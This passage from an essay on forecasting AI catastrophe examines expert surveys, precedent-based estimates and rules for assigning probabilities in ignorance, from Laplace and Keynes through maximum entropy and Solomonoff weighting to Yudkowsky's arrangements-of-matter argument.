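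Uncertainty about the inputs to a forecast can also seem to lower the risk. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest run by the Future Fund, treats catastrophe from an out-of-control AI as a chain of six steps that must all happen, including that developers have strong incentives to build such systems and that the systems are harder to make safe than to make attractive. In a survey of 42 people, the average probabilities for the steps ranged from 57% to 97%, and multiplying them gives 18.7%. The essay argues that these averages are misleading because people are so unsure about each step. Its best estimate is 1.6%, and it concludes that the true risk is more likely than not to be below 3%.

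A shorter chain shows what is right about this. Suppose that catastrophe takes two independent steps, and that the probability of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. Multiplying gives four equally likely levels of risk: 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Three of the four are below 10%, so the risk is probably low. But a forecaster asked for a single probability should give the average of the four, which is 25%. Assigning each step a probability of 50% and ignoring the uncertainty gives the same result.

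Uncertainty about the steps has changed what the forecaster expects to learn but not the probability they assign to catastrophe. The essay acknowledges that a pessimist could draw the opposite lesson from its result, since the risk is probably very high in the worlds where it isn't low. Its advice to spend more on finding out which kind of world this is follows from either lesson.

### What happens if precedent fails

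In practice, few people adjust the spread of a curve. They are more likely to think that past technologies suggest a low risk, but that AI may be so different that the past is no guide. A formula can represent this state of mind:

P = (1 − w)q + w·r.

Here q is the probability of catastrophe estimated from precedent, w is the weight the forecaster puts on the possibility that precedent is a poor guide, and r is the probability of catastrophe if it is. The total probability of catastrophe is a weighted average of q and r, with weight 1 − w on q and w on r.

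Suppose the record of earlier inventions suggests a 0.1% probability of catastrophe, and a forecaster sees a 20% chance that this record doesn't apply to AI. The forecaster's probability of catastrophe if it doesn't apply is r. If r is 1%, the total is 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 1%, or about 0.3%. If r is 50%, the total is about 10%, and if r is 99%, it is about 20%. Three forecasters who chose these values would agree about the past and about how novel AI is, but the highest total would be about 70 times the lowest.

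Greater doubt about precedent raises the total only when r is higher than q. An optimist who starts from a base rate of 0.1% will nearly always meet this condition, since almost any estimate for the unfamiliar case is higher. Someone who starts from the fate of species displaced by more intelligent ones might have a q of 95%. With r at 50% and w at 20%, that person's total would fall to 86%.

The same formula applies to extreme benefit, and the symmetry argument limits r. If the two extremes are equally likely once precedent fails, neither can have a probability above 50%. With w at 20%, a forecaster who accepts this symmetry can assign catastrophe at most about 10%, and only by ruling out every moderate outcome once precedent fails. A forecaster with r at 99% has at most 1% left for all other outcomes, including extreme benefit, so novelty alone cannot explain the 99%.

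Some of the best-known disagreements involve w as well. Field (2025) contrasts two experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, considers it effectively zero. With q at 0.1%, a total of 99% requires both w and r to be about 99% or more, while a total near zero requires only one of them to be tiny. LeCun could think that AI is much like earlier technologies, or quite unlike them but harmless. Among people with views between these two who accept that precedent has a fair chance of failing, the disagreement is mainly about r. They could set r by applying a rule for assigning probabilities in ignorance, or by arguing from what advanced AI would be like.

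Forecasts from 2026 give a rough real example. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys computer scientists, economists and other experts, along with the general public and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026 it asked for the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put this at 2% by 2100 if AI progress was slow, and at 10% if progress by 2030 was rapid. In the slow scenario AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

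If these were the only two scenarios, a forecaster who held both figures and gave the rapid scenario a 25% chance would arrive at a total of 4%. At 75%, the total would be 8%. News that AI is improving faster than expected would raise w, the probability of the rapid scenario, and so raise the total, even if the forecaster's opinion of what rapid progress would bring stayed the same. Such news came in the spring. The median expert had predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May METR put Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

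The panel's 10% is far below the r of someone who expects almost every unfamiliar outcome to be fatal. The definitions differ, however, because the panel was asked about the number of deaths, not permanent harm.

### How researchers divide their expectations

The 2023 survey of AI researchers offers evidence on whether people who think about AI expect both extremes. Besides its questions on extinction, it asked respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five long-run results. These ranged from "extremely good", with rapid growth in human flourishing as the example, through "more or less neutral" to "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. This scale is close to the five-point line.

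In the survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these net optimists, or about a third of all respondents, gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Among the net pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes. One respondent in ten gave at least a 25% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

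These answers fit a wide forecast better than they fit two camps, one expecting paradise and the other expecting doom. But the median respondent gave 10% to the extremely good end and only 5% to the extremely bad end. In the journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compare this with a 2016 survey, in which the medians were 20% and 5%. The good tail had halved while the bad one had not changed, which is hard to describe as widening. None of this shows why people answered as they did. A researcher could give some probability to both extremes because of specific beliefs about AI, without thinking about precedent.

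*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a similar survey from 2019 in which 11% of respondents put all their probability on good outcomes and none on neutral or bad ones. It suggests that this could be overconfidence.

The wording of the question also affects the estimates. The mean for the "extremely bad" box was 9%, well below the 16.2% from the direct question about extinction, even though the box covered at least as many kinds of disaster and respondents had to assume the machines existed. Respondents also had to divide 100% among five boxes, which may have lowered the figure. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how researchers asked. Estimates were far lower when people first saw the odds of some rare events.

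The respondents were experts in AI, not in forecasting, and their forecasts of its speed have been unreliable. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which they gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance moved from 2060 to 2047. In 2023 their combined forecast gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. Three years later Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems. These errors about speed are a reason to suspect that the respondents' forecasts were too narrow, though we can't tell from them whether the respondents were too hopeful or too gloomy about the results.

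In a more recent survey, researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about the technology. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the answers did not support the idea of a field fixated on existential risk. This is compatible with the 2023 figures, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% probability and still worry most about something more likely. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) covers another survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, about 35% had said that slower progress would make them most optimistic. The questions are too different to measure a trend, and support for slowing down is consistent with either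 wide uncertainty or a pessimistic forecast.

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the 2023 extinction question. The median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than among human experts. This range shows how closely the models agree on one number, not how wide a forecast any model would give if asked about good outcomes as well. The models' estimates also aren't independent, because the models learned from much of the same text.

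The 2026 LEAP surveys are the closest recent counterpart to the five-box question, although they cover harms and benefits separately. In April and May, experts gave an average probability of 35% that AI's effect on society by 2040 would be comparable to electricity's, 24% that it would be comparable to agriculture's and 11% that it would be comparable to the rise of humans. These forecasts spread widely over the size of the effect but don't specify whether it would be good or bad. When asked about direction, 57.5% of experts expected AI's effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive, compared with 42% of the public.

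The survey on benefits followed in June and July. The median expert expected American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if progress is rapid, compared with 85 if it is slow. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* also reports that the median expert gave a one-in-ten chance of advanced economies growing by at least 10% in 2050, around five times their recent rate. The panel therefore forecast both greater harms and greater benefits if progress is faster. But these benefits are not as extreme as mass death, and the experts expected people to be barely more satisfied with their lives. The results are also medians for separate questions, so they do not show how any one expert would divide 100% between the extremes.

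When panellists were asked how many of the ten largest economies would be authoritarian by 2040, those who gave higher numbers argued that rapid AI progress "widens the range of political outcomes" and adds most of the new probability to less democratic ones. They reasoned that AI strengthens the tools of surveillance, censorship and repression.

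## How to assign probabilities in ignorance

A forecaster who doubts that precedent applies to AI needs a value for r, the probability of catastrophe if precedent fails. Without frequencies to go on, the forecaster can use a rule that turns ignorance into probabilities. The two best-known rules are to give every possible case the same probability, and to choose the least informative distribution that fits the known facts. Both work well for dice, but for AI they can produce almost any probability of catastrophe, because the answer depends on how the forecaster divides or measures the possibilities.

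### Equally possible cases

In *Essay on probabilities*, which grew out of a 1795 lecture, the French mathematician Laplace reduced questions of chance to equally possible cases, meaning cases that "we may be equally undecided about". The probability of an event is then the number of cases in which it happens divided by the total number of cases. For example, two dice can land in 36 equally possible ways. Six of these add up to seven and one adds up to two, so the probability of a seven is 6/36 and the probability of a two is 1/36.

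The principle of indifference, which Keynes named in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), assigns the same probability to several alternatives if we know of no reason to favour one over the others. *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* (Huemer 2009) gives a simple argument for it. Suppose a probability measures how much reason someone has to believe a statement. A person with no reason to favour either A or B over the other has as much reason to believe A as B, so the two probabilities must be equal.

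The principle of indifference assigns equal probabilities to outcomes when we have no reason to favour one. It works for dice because we also have a physical reason to expect each face equally often. Norton points out in *Problems for Probability* that people make dice as nearly perfect cubes and roll them vigorously. Norton shows why such knowledge matters with two coins on display. If someone tossed them fairly, the chance of one head and one tail is 1/2. If a collector laid them out to show both sides, the chance is close to 1. A visitor who doesn't know how the coins got there can't work out the probability just by listing the ways they could lie.

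Laplace called judging which cases are equally possible "one of the most delicate points" of the theory. Physicists had to settle by experiment which cases are equally possible for particles. Suppose that each of two particles can be in either of two states. If the four ways of placing them are equally likely, they share a state half the time. This rule looks the most natural, but no known particle follows it. Swapping two photons doesn't make a new case, so there are three equally likely cases, and the photons share a state in two of them. Two electrons never share a state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* observes that all three rules come from applying indifference to different divisions of the possibilities.

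### Several answers to one question

Scott Alexander's rule of giving 50% to any statement we know nothing about can produce inconsistent probabilities. Keynes imagined a book whose colour we don't know. If we give red a probability of 1/2 because we have no reason to prefer "red" or "not red", the same reasoning gives 1/2 to black and 1/2 to blue. These add up to 3/2, but the book can be only one colour, so the total can't exceed 1.

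Keynes tried to save the principle by applying it only to alternatives that can't be split into further alternatives of the same kind. "Not red" splits into black, blue and other colours, so the principle doesn't give it the same probability as "red". The restriction also deals with his example of guessing where a man lives when we know nothing about the area or population of the world's countries. The man seems as likely to live in Great Britain as in France, and as likely to live in Ireland as in France. That makes him twice as likely to live in the British Isles as in France, yet treating the British Isles as one place would make the two equally likely.

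Some quantities, such as length, can be split without end. In *Indifference*, the philosopher van Fraassen describes a factory that makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 cm. If every length is equally likely, the probability that the next cube has an edge of 1 cm or less is 1/2. But a cube with a 1 cm edge has faces of 1 square centimetre, out of a possible 4, so if every area is equally likely, the probability is 1/4. Its volume is 1 cubic centimetre, out of a possible 8, so if every volume is equally likely, the probability is 1/8. Length, area and volume all describe the same cubes, and someone who knows nothing else about the factory has no reason to prefer one.

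The mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the most famous puzzle of this kind in 1889. It starts with an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with all three corners on the circle. If a chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle, is drawn at random, how likely is it to be longer than a side of the triangle?

- Fix one end of the chord at a corner of the triangle and let the other end fall anywhere on the circle with equal probability. The corners divide the circle into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side only if it ends on the far arc. The probability is 1/3.
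- Let the chord's distance from the centre take any value from zero to the radius with equal probability. The chord is longer than a side if this distance is less than half the radius. The probability is 1/2.
- Let the chord's midpoint fall anywhere inside the circle with equal probability. The chord is longer than a side if the midpoint lies within an inner circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

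Bertrand thought that none of the answers was right or wrong because the question was badly posed, and most later writers agreed. Van Fraassen observes that this reply gives up the principle, which was supposed to supply an answer precisely when the question leaves something out.

The same problem arises with a finite list of outcomes, as in an example from Norton. Thirteen squares form a diamond, with rows of 1, 3, 5, 3 and 1, and somebody has picked one square. If the five rows are equally likely, the top and bottom squares each have a probability of 1/5, and since both lie in the middle column, that column has a probability of at least 2/5. But the diamond looks the same when turned on its side, and if the five columns are equally likely, the middle column has a probability of 1/5.

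### Dividing up the future of AI

The same thing happens when a forecaster applies the principle to AI. Each row of the table shows one way to divide the possible outcomes (a partition) and the result of giving every case the same probability. The last two rows cover only extinction, because a count of people or atoms doesn't show who controls the future.

| Partition | Equally likely cases | Result |
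|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe or no catastrophe | 2 | Catastrophe 1/2 |
| A list of scenarios, one of them catastrophic | 100 | Catastrophe 1/100 |
| Five grades from very bad to very good | 5 | Catastrophe 1/5 |
| Number of people alive, from 0 to N | N + 1 | Extinction almost 0 |
| Possible arrangements of the matter on Earth | Too many to count | Extinction almost 1 |

The first row has the same fault as "red or not red". "No catastrophe" covers stagnation, modest improvement, flourishing and much else, so Keynes's restriction rules this partition out. Using the hundred scenarios is no better, because the resulting probability depends on how many catastrophic ones the writer thinks to include.

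Whoever drew up the five-grade scale chose to include as many bad outcomes as good ones, which makes it look fairer. If extinction and the permanent loss of human control are listed separately, there are six equally likely cases, two of them catastrophic, and the probability of catastrophe rises from 1/5 to 1/3. An optimist could just as well lower it by dividing flourishing into several kinds. The claim that ignorance makes catastrophe and flourishing equally likely therefore depends on choosing a scale with one grade for each.

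The next row makes extinction seem almost impossible because it treats every possible number of survivors as equally likely. If N is 10 billion, zero is one case among 10,000,000,001, and the chance that fewer than 100 million people survive is only about 1%. But whatever killed all but a few thousand people might well kill the rest, so what we know about how disasters work is a reason to give zero more weight than nearby numbers.

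Counting arrangements of matter gives the opposite result. A living body needs its atoms in particular places, so nearly every rearrangement of the atoms on the Earth's surface would leave nobody alive. But this is just as true without AI. The same count would imply that humanity, trees and buildings will all be gone by next Tuesday. Nobody believes this, because next Tuesday's arrangement will develop from today's by ordinary physical processes. Using the count to forecast the effects of AI therefore requires a reason to think that AI would break this continuity. Yudkowsky has such a reason in mind when he appeals to maximum entropy and to the odds of winning a lottery.

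### Maximum entropy

The principle of indifference has no way to use partial knowledge. A gambler may know that a die is biased without knowing how likely each face is. The physicist Edwin Jaynes promoted a more general rule for such cases, based on a quantity called entropy:

H = −Σ p log p.

Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. To calculate it, we multiply each outcome's probability p by the logarithm of p, add up the results and change the sign. Entropy is 0 when we are certain of the outcome and highest when the outcomes are equally likely. For a six-sided die with equal chances, it is log 6, or about 1.79 using natural logarithms. The rule of maximum entropy is to list what we know as constraints and then choose, among the distributions that satisfy them, the one with the highest entropy. If we know only that there are six faces, the rule gives each of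 them 1/6, as the principle of indifference does.

Jaynes's best-known example, from lectures he gave in 1962, is a die whose average over many rolls is 4.5. A fair die would average 3.5. Many distributions have an average of 4.5. The die might always land on 4 or 5, half the time each, which has an entropy of 0.69. But then it could never land on 6, and the average is no evidence for that. The distribution with the highest entropy, about 1.61, has the form

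p(k) = xᵏ / (x + x² + x³ + x⁴ + x⁵ + x⁶),

where k is the number on the face. Each face is x times as likely as the one below it, and the average comes to 4.5 when x is about 1.45. The probabilities of the faces from 1 to 6 are then about 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.17, 0.24 and 0.35. These favour high numbers just enough to produce the known average.

We can do the same with the five-point scale for AI, which runs from −2 (catastrophe) to +2 (unprecedented flourishing). Without any constraint, each grade gets 20%. If the average has to be +0.5, the probabilities from worst to best are about 11%, 14%, 19%, 24% and 31%. An average of −0.5 reverses them and puts catastrophe at 31%. These departures from 20% come entirely from the assumed average, which has a much weaker basis than the average for the die. Jaynes's gambler could observe the average by rolling the die many times, but nobody has watched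 a series of civilisations develop AI. An average of +0.5 would therefore be an opinion about what the forecaster is trying to find out.

In 1980 John Shore and Rodney Johnson gave a strong argument for the rule. They assumed that any consistent method of revising probabilities should give a single answer, which should not change when the problem is described in different coordinates. It should also give the same result whether independent systems are treated separately or together, and likewise for separate groups of outcomes within one system. They proved that only one method meets these requirements. It starts with an existing distribution, the prior, and chooses the distribution that satisfies the new constraints and differs least from the prior, as measured by relative entropy. If the prior gives every outcome equal probability, this is the same as maximising H.

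Their proof is about revising a prior and does not provide one. To get a probability of AI catastrophe from it, a forecaster would need a justified starting distribution over outcomes and a trustworthy constraint, such as a known average.

In 1971, Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony found that maximum entropy conflicts with ordinary probability theory. An example with three outcomes shows the conflict. Suppose a forecaster gives harm (−1), no change (0) and benefit (+1) a probability of 1/3 each, expects to learn the true average later, and will then apply maximum entropy. If the average is +0.5, the new probabilities will be about 12%, 27% and 62%. If it is −0.5, they will be the same in reverse order. The probability of no change falls to 27% in both cases. Under maximum entropy, the probability changes by the same factor from each outcome to the next, so the middle probability can never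 exceed 1/3, and it equals 1/3 only if the average is exactly 0.

Today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster expects to hold after learning more, as it did in Ben Garfinkel's example of a 10% estimate that will probably fall. The forecaster with three outcomes can meet this condition only by being certain that the average outcome will be 0, which is odd for someone supposedly ignorant. A defender of maximum entropy can reply that the average outcome is part of the problem's description, not a fact learned later. This reply is more convincing for a textbook exercise than for AI, where people revise their expectations every few months as evidence comes in.

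Teddy Seidenfeld extended this objection in *Entropy and Uncertainty* (1986) and also showed that the probabilities maximum entropy assigns depend on how the outcomes are divided, even when the constraints stay the same. With the five grades for AI and an average of +0.5, catastrophe has a probability of about 11%. If extinction and the permanent loss of control count as separate cases, both scored −2, the total for catastrophe rises to about 15%, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new. Maximum entropy therefore has the same problem that Keynes found in the principle of indifference.

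### Choosing a scale

On a continuous scale, such as the length of a cube's edge, the formula for entropy needs an extra ingredient:

H = −∫ p(x) log [p(x) / m(x)] dx.

Here p(x) is the probability density, meaning the probability per unit of the scale near x, and the integral ∫ replaces the sum. The base measure, m(x), is a set of starting weights on the scale. A distribution counts as spread out or concentrated only relative to those weights. With no constraints, and with weights that add up to 1, H is highest when p equals m, so the method returns the weights that the forecaster put in. For the cube factory, weights spread evenly over length give a probability of 1/2, and weights spread evenly over volume give 1/8. The formula for a finite list also has a base measure, but it is easy to overlook because every case has the same weight.

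Equal weights don't give an answer on an unbounded scale, because the forecaster can always increase the entropy by spreading the probability more thinly. The forecaster needs a constraint to get an answer, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no general theory of which constraint to use.

The symmetry argument holds that a lack of precedent should widen a forecast towards good and bad outcomes alike. Suppose the scale of outcomes has no limit in either direction, equal intervals on it get equal starting weight, and the forecaster fixes the mean and variance. The distribution with the highest entropy is then the normal curve, which is symmetric around its mean. A forecaster might take this as proof of the symmetry argument.

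Many quantities have a floor, however. The world's wealth can't fall below zero. If the forecaster measures wealth as a multiple of today's, keeps the weights even and fixes only the mean, the result is the exponential distribution. With a mean of μ its density is

p(x) = (1/μ) e^(−x/μ).

The distribution is highest at zero and has a long right tail. If its mean is 1, today's level of wealth, the forecaster has a 63% chance of being poorer than today and a 37% chance of being richer. The chance of losing at least half of today's wealth is 39%, while the chance of gaining at least that much is 22%. The forecaster has no particular view about AI, and the lopsided result comes from the floor at zero and the choice of even weights.

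Economists often measure wealth by its logarithm, so that each tenfold change counts as one step. A forecaster might use a normal distribution on that scale, centred on today's wealth, with a standard deviation of one step. Wealth then has a 16% chance of falling below a tenth of today's level and a 16% chance of rising above ten times that level. Although both changes are at least one step, the fall loses between 90% and 100% of today's wealth, while the rise adds at least nine times today's wealth. The median is today's level, but the mean is about 14 times as high because enormous gains, though unlikely, raise it.

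A forecaster who instead wanted symmetry in wealth itself, centred on today's level, would have to rule out anything more than a doubling, because wealth can't fall by more than its current amount and symmetry limits gains to the same amount. A forecast symmetric on the logarithmic scale avoids this limit, but it gives zero wealth no probability because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. If extinction means zero wealth, the forecast gives extinction no probability either.

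Changing the scale of an existing forecast does not change the probability of any event. A 16% chance of losing nine tenths of the world's wealth is 16% on any scale. The choice of scale affects the forecast only when someone uses symmetry or evenness to produce the probabilities. Premise (4) of the symmetry argument, that the distribution should widen on both sides, can still hold. But the stronger claim that it should widen equally on both sides depends on the choice of scale, which the forecaster has to defend on other grounds. Someone who gets a high probability of catastrophe by giving equal weight to arrangements of matter has made a similar choice.

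### Symmetry between problems

Jaynes thought people had given up on the principle of indifference too quickly. In *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973), he turned Bertrand's puzzle into an experiment in which someone tosses long straws onto a floor with a circle drawn on it. The puzzle doesn't specify the circle's exact size or position, so Jaynes argued that if it has a definite answer, that answer must stay the same when the circle is slightly larger or a little to one side.

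This condition rules out two of the three answers. If the midpoints of the chords were spread evenly over one circle, as the answer of 1/4 requires, the same straws could not produce evenly spread midpoints in a second circle that overlapped the first. The answer of 1/3 fails in a similar way. The condition is met only if the chords' distances from the centre are evenly spread, so the answer is 1/2. Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, tossed broom straws at a circle five inches across until 128 had landed on it, and the lengths of the chords closely matched the prediction.

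Jaynes concluded that we should apply indifference to problems rather than events. Our intuitions about which events are equally likely are unreliable, but we can often tell that two problems are the same in every respect that matters. He called the set of changes that leave a problem the same, such as moving the circle, a transformation group.

Drory (2015) argues that this does not settle the puzzle. The symmetries impose different mathematical requirements depending on how one imagines choosing the chords, and each of the three classical answers can satisfy them. Tossing straws confirms the answer only for straws. Jaynes allowed that a precise enough machine could toss them to produce any distribution on a given circle. His argument relied on a fact about people and straws, that ordinary people lack the skill to do this.

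van Fraassen tests the method on his cubes. If the unit of length is irrelevant, the right starting weights are even in the logarithm of length. Suppose the edges are between 1 and 3 cm. The probability that an edge is below 2 cm is then log 2 / log 3, or about 63%. The method gives the same figure for the probability that a face is below 4 square centimetres, so the paradox disappears.

The same difficulty arises with a mixture of wine and water. A glass holds 10 cc of liquid, including at least 1 cc each of wine and water. How likely is it to hold at least 5 cc of water? The answer is 27% if we spread probability evenly over the logarithm of water's share of the total, but 50% if we spread it evenly over the logarithm of the ratio of wine to water. Jaynes conceded that he saw no clear way to apply his method to a problem like this. He suggested that the problem leaves so much unspecified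 that no answer could satisfy all the symmetries.

To apply the method to AI, a forecaster would need a change that turns the question about AI's effects into an equivalent one, as moving a circle a few inches clearly does for a question about the circle. The natural candidate is to swap catastrophe with unprecedented flourishing, but these differ in what would cause them and in whether people could undo them. Even if the forecaster accepted the swap, it would show only that the two are equally probable, whether at 1% each or 40% each. That would support the symmetry argument, but accepting the swap comes close to assuming the argument's conclusion.

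### Starting from what explains the rest

Huemer proposes a different way to choose among partitions. He begins with a driver, Sue, who took between one and two hours to drive 100 miles. If every duration is equally likely, the chance that the trip took an hour and a half or less is 1/2. But her average speed was between 50 and 100 miles an hour, and the trip took an hour and a half or less if she averaged at least 66⅔. If every speed is equally likely, the chance is 2/3.

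Huemer applies indifference only to the most basic variable in the order of explanation. Causes come before their effects, earlier events before later ones, and the parts of an object before the whole. Sue's speed explains how long the trip took, so the restriction favours 2/3. For the cube factory, the answer depends on how the cubes are made. Length comes first if a machine cuts the edges to length, but volume comes first if a designer specified the volume and worked out the edges from it.

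Huemer mainly wants to explain why we can learn from experience, but his discussion also bears on the record of past technologies. Alexander counts a hundred or so major inventions, none of which killed everyone. If every possible sequence of harmless and fatal inventions was equally likely beforehand, we learn nothing from this record, and the next invention has a 1/2 chance of being fatal. If instead every possible proportion of fatal inventions was equally likely, the probability that the next invention will be harmless after N harmless ones is (N + 1)/(N + 2), as Laplace showed. With N at 100, the chance that the next invention is fatal is 1/102, or about 1%.

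Both calculations use the principle of indifference, and Keynes would have favoured the one that gives 1/2. He considered an urn holding black and white balls in an unknown proportion. With four balls, there are six ways for half of them to be black but only four ways for a quarter to be, so he treated the individual arrangements as equally likely, rather than the proportions, because only the arrangements are indivisible. If we treat inventions the same way, even a perfect safety record is no evidence that the next one will be safe, which is hard to accept. Huemer uses explanatory priority to defend starting distributions that allow us to learn from experience. But the 1% figure still assumes that AI belongs with the earlier inventions, which people dispute when they call it unprecedented.

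Huemer's restriction rules out some of the partitions for AI. The number of people alive at the end is an effect of earlier events, so it is a poor place to start. Arrangements of matter are harder to judge. Parts are more basic than wholes, which seems to favour starting with arrangements of matter, but earlier events are also more basic than later ones, and we already know a great deal about how matter is arranged today. The more basic variables are probably things like how developers train their systems, which goals result and how much control people keep.

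A forecaster would still have to list these variables, give each a range and choose a scale. For spending on safety research, for example, the forecaster could spread probability evenly over dollars or over the logarithm of dollars. The forecaster would also need a model of how the variables together lead to catastrophe or prevent it, and the resulting probability would depend mostly on that model. The question remains whether equal weights are reasonable even for something as basic as an AI's goals.

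### Weighting by simplicity

The remaining proposal weights hypotheses by simplicity rather than equally. In *Simplicity and indifference*, the philosopher Schwarz reads the principle of indifference as a rule that alternatives which are similar in some respect should have equal prior probability. Schwarz says the difficulty is explaining what counts as similar. One possible answer is simplicity, so that equally simple hypotheses get equal weight and simpler ones get more than complicated ones.

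In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff worked out a precise way to give simpler hypotheses more weight. He represented each hypothesis as a computer program that generates predictions, and gave it a weight proportional to 2^(−L), where L is the length of the shortest such program in bits (zeros and ones). Each extra bit therefore halves the weight. Infinitely many hypotheses can each get a positive probability this way, because the weights shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total.

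For the cube factory, the hypotheses might be that the process is even in length, in area or in volume. Suppose length takes the shortest program, area needs one more bit and volume needs two. The weights are then in the ratio 4:2:1, and the probability of an edge of 1 cm or less is

(4 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 + 1 × 1/8) / 7 = 37.5%.

This combines the rival answers into one, but the result depends on the programming language. In a language built around volume, the program for length might be the longest, since length is the cube root of volume. Reversing the weights to 1:2:4 lowers the answer to about 21%.

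Solomonoff's defenders reply that the choice of language matters less as evidence accumulates. Changing the language can add only a fixed number of bits to any program, and enough data will outweigh that. This reply works well for the factory, where we can measure a few thousand cubes, but it helps much less with an event that can happen only once. If two languages differ by 20 bits in how they rank two hypotheses about AI, the relative weights they assign differ by a factor of about a million, and we may not have time to collect the evidence that would correct this.

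To get a probability of AI catastrophe this way, a forecaster would have to justify a choice of programming language, add up the weights of all the hypotheses that fit what we know so far, and find the share of that total held by hypotheses that predict catastrophe. No one can do this calculation exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a given set of predictions. Nor can a forecaster use the length of an English sentence instead. "Everyone dies" and "everyone lives" are both short, but the relevant length is that of a program that produces the whole history leading up to either outcome.

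Norton draws a more radical conclusion from the paradoxes. He accepts that people should treat two possibilities alike when they have no reason to prefer either, but he thinks the mistake is to assume that this requires giving them equal probabilities, or any probabilities at all.

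## The reply that most possible futures contain no humans

Norton would not assign probabilities under some kinds of ignorance. Eliezer Yudkowsky is willing to, and he thinks people who do so properly will expect humanity to die out. In his view, someone who gives AI a 50% chance of turning out well makes the same mistake as someone who gives himself a 50% chance of winning the lottery.

### The lottery and other antipredictions

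Yudkowsky told that man's story in 2008. A new national lottery was starting in Australia, and a reporter asked a passer-by about his odds of winning. "Fifty-fifty," he said, because either he would win or he wouldn't. He had applied the principle of indifference to those two cases, when he should have applied it to the possible combinations of balls. If a lottery draws six balls from 45, there are 8,145,060 combinations, and a ticket wins with one of them.

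If someone told the man that he wouldn't win, he might ask how they could be so sure. Yudkowsky calls this kind of forecast an antiprediction. It follows from spreading probability evenly over a large space of possibilities, but it startles a listener who has been thinking about one small corner of that space. Another of his examples is about aliens, which on television usually have two arms, two legs and five fingers on each hand. "They won't look like humans" is an antiprediction because the human shape is one of a vast number of possible shapes. He also antipredicts that aliens will have no sense of humour.

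The forecast about humour is less secure than the one about the lottery. One reader replied that useful traits are likely to be common, so if humour is useful, we shouldn't be surprised to find it in other minds. By contrast, counting lottery combinations gives the right odds because the organisers use a machine that makes every combination equally likely, not because combinations are a finer division than "win" and "lose". Dividing the draw more finely still, by which way up each ball lands, wouldn't change the ticket's chance.

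Yudkowsky also used the idea to forecast how quickly an AI might go from below human intelligence to far above it. He noted that human timescales have no special place on an exponential scale running from the Planck time, an extremely short unit used in physics, to the age of the universe. If we spread probability evenly over that scale, the AI has an 81% chance of taking less than a week, a 6% chance of taking between a week and a century, and a 13% chance of taking longer. If we spread it evenly over years instead, the chance that the AI takes less than a century is about one in 138 million. The two calculations show how much an antiprediction can depend on the choice of scale. Yudkowsky admitted his version was "pretty naive". In 2023 he said that AI had stayed near the human level for longer than he had pictured, though that doesn't refute the forecast, which was about an AI that improves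 itself.

### Arrangements of matter

Yudkowsky applied the idea to human survival in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. People tell him that AI could be good or evil, so the odds must be 50-50. His answer is that we can be ignorant about a much wider range of outcomes, of which good ones are a fairly small part. He suggested that someone who claims to be very unsure should treat most possible arrangements of the solar system's molecules as equally probable. Hardly any of those arrangements contain humans, so that person should be almost certain that humans will be gone.

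The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Being very unsure about the future means spreading probability evenly over the possibilities.
2. The right possibilities are finely divided ones, such as arrangements of matter, rather than "good" and "bad".
3. Humans are alive in only a tiny share of those possibilities.
4. So someone who is very unsure should expect humans to die out, and it is survival that needs special evidence.

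The first premise requires far more ignorance than most people mean when they say they are unsure. A voter who has no idea who will win an election still knows the winner will be one of the candidates. Similarly, someone who has no idea how AI will affect jobs or wars still knows a good deal about where the Earth's atoms are and how they move.

Yudkowsky has himself described a kind of ignorance that leads to a much lower figure. In *Transcript Yudkowsky on Bankless follow up Q and A*, he considers a person who knows only that people have said both nuclear weapons and AI would destroy the world. Nuclear weapons have not done so, and from that one case Laplace's rule gives AI at most a 1/3 chance of doing it. Yudkowsky argues that this person should learn how the two technologies work. The advice is sensible, but anyone who follows it is no longer reasoning from ignorance.

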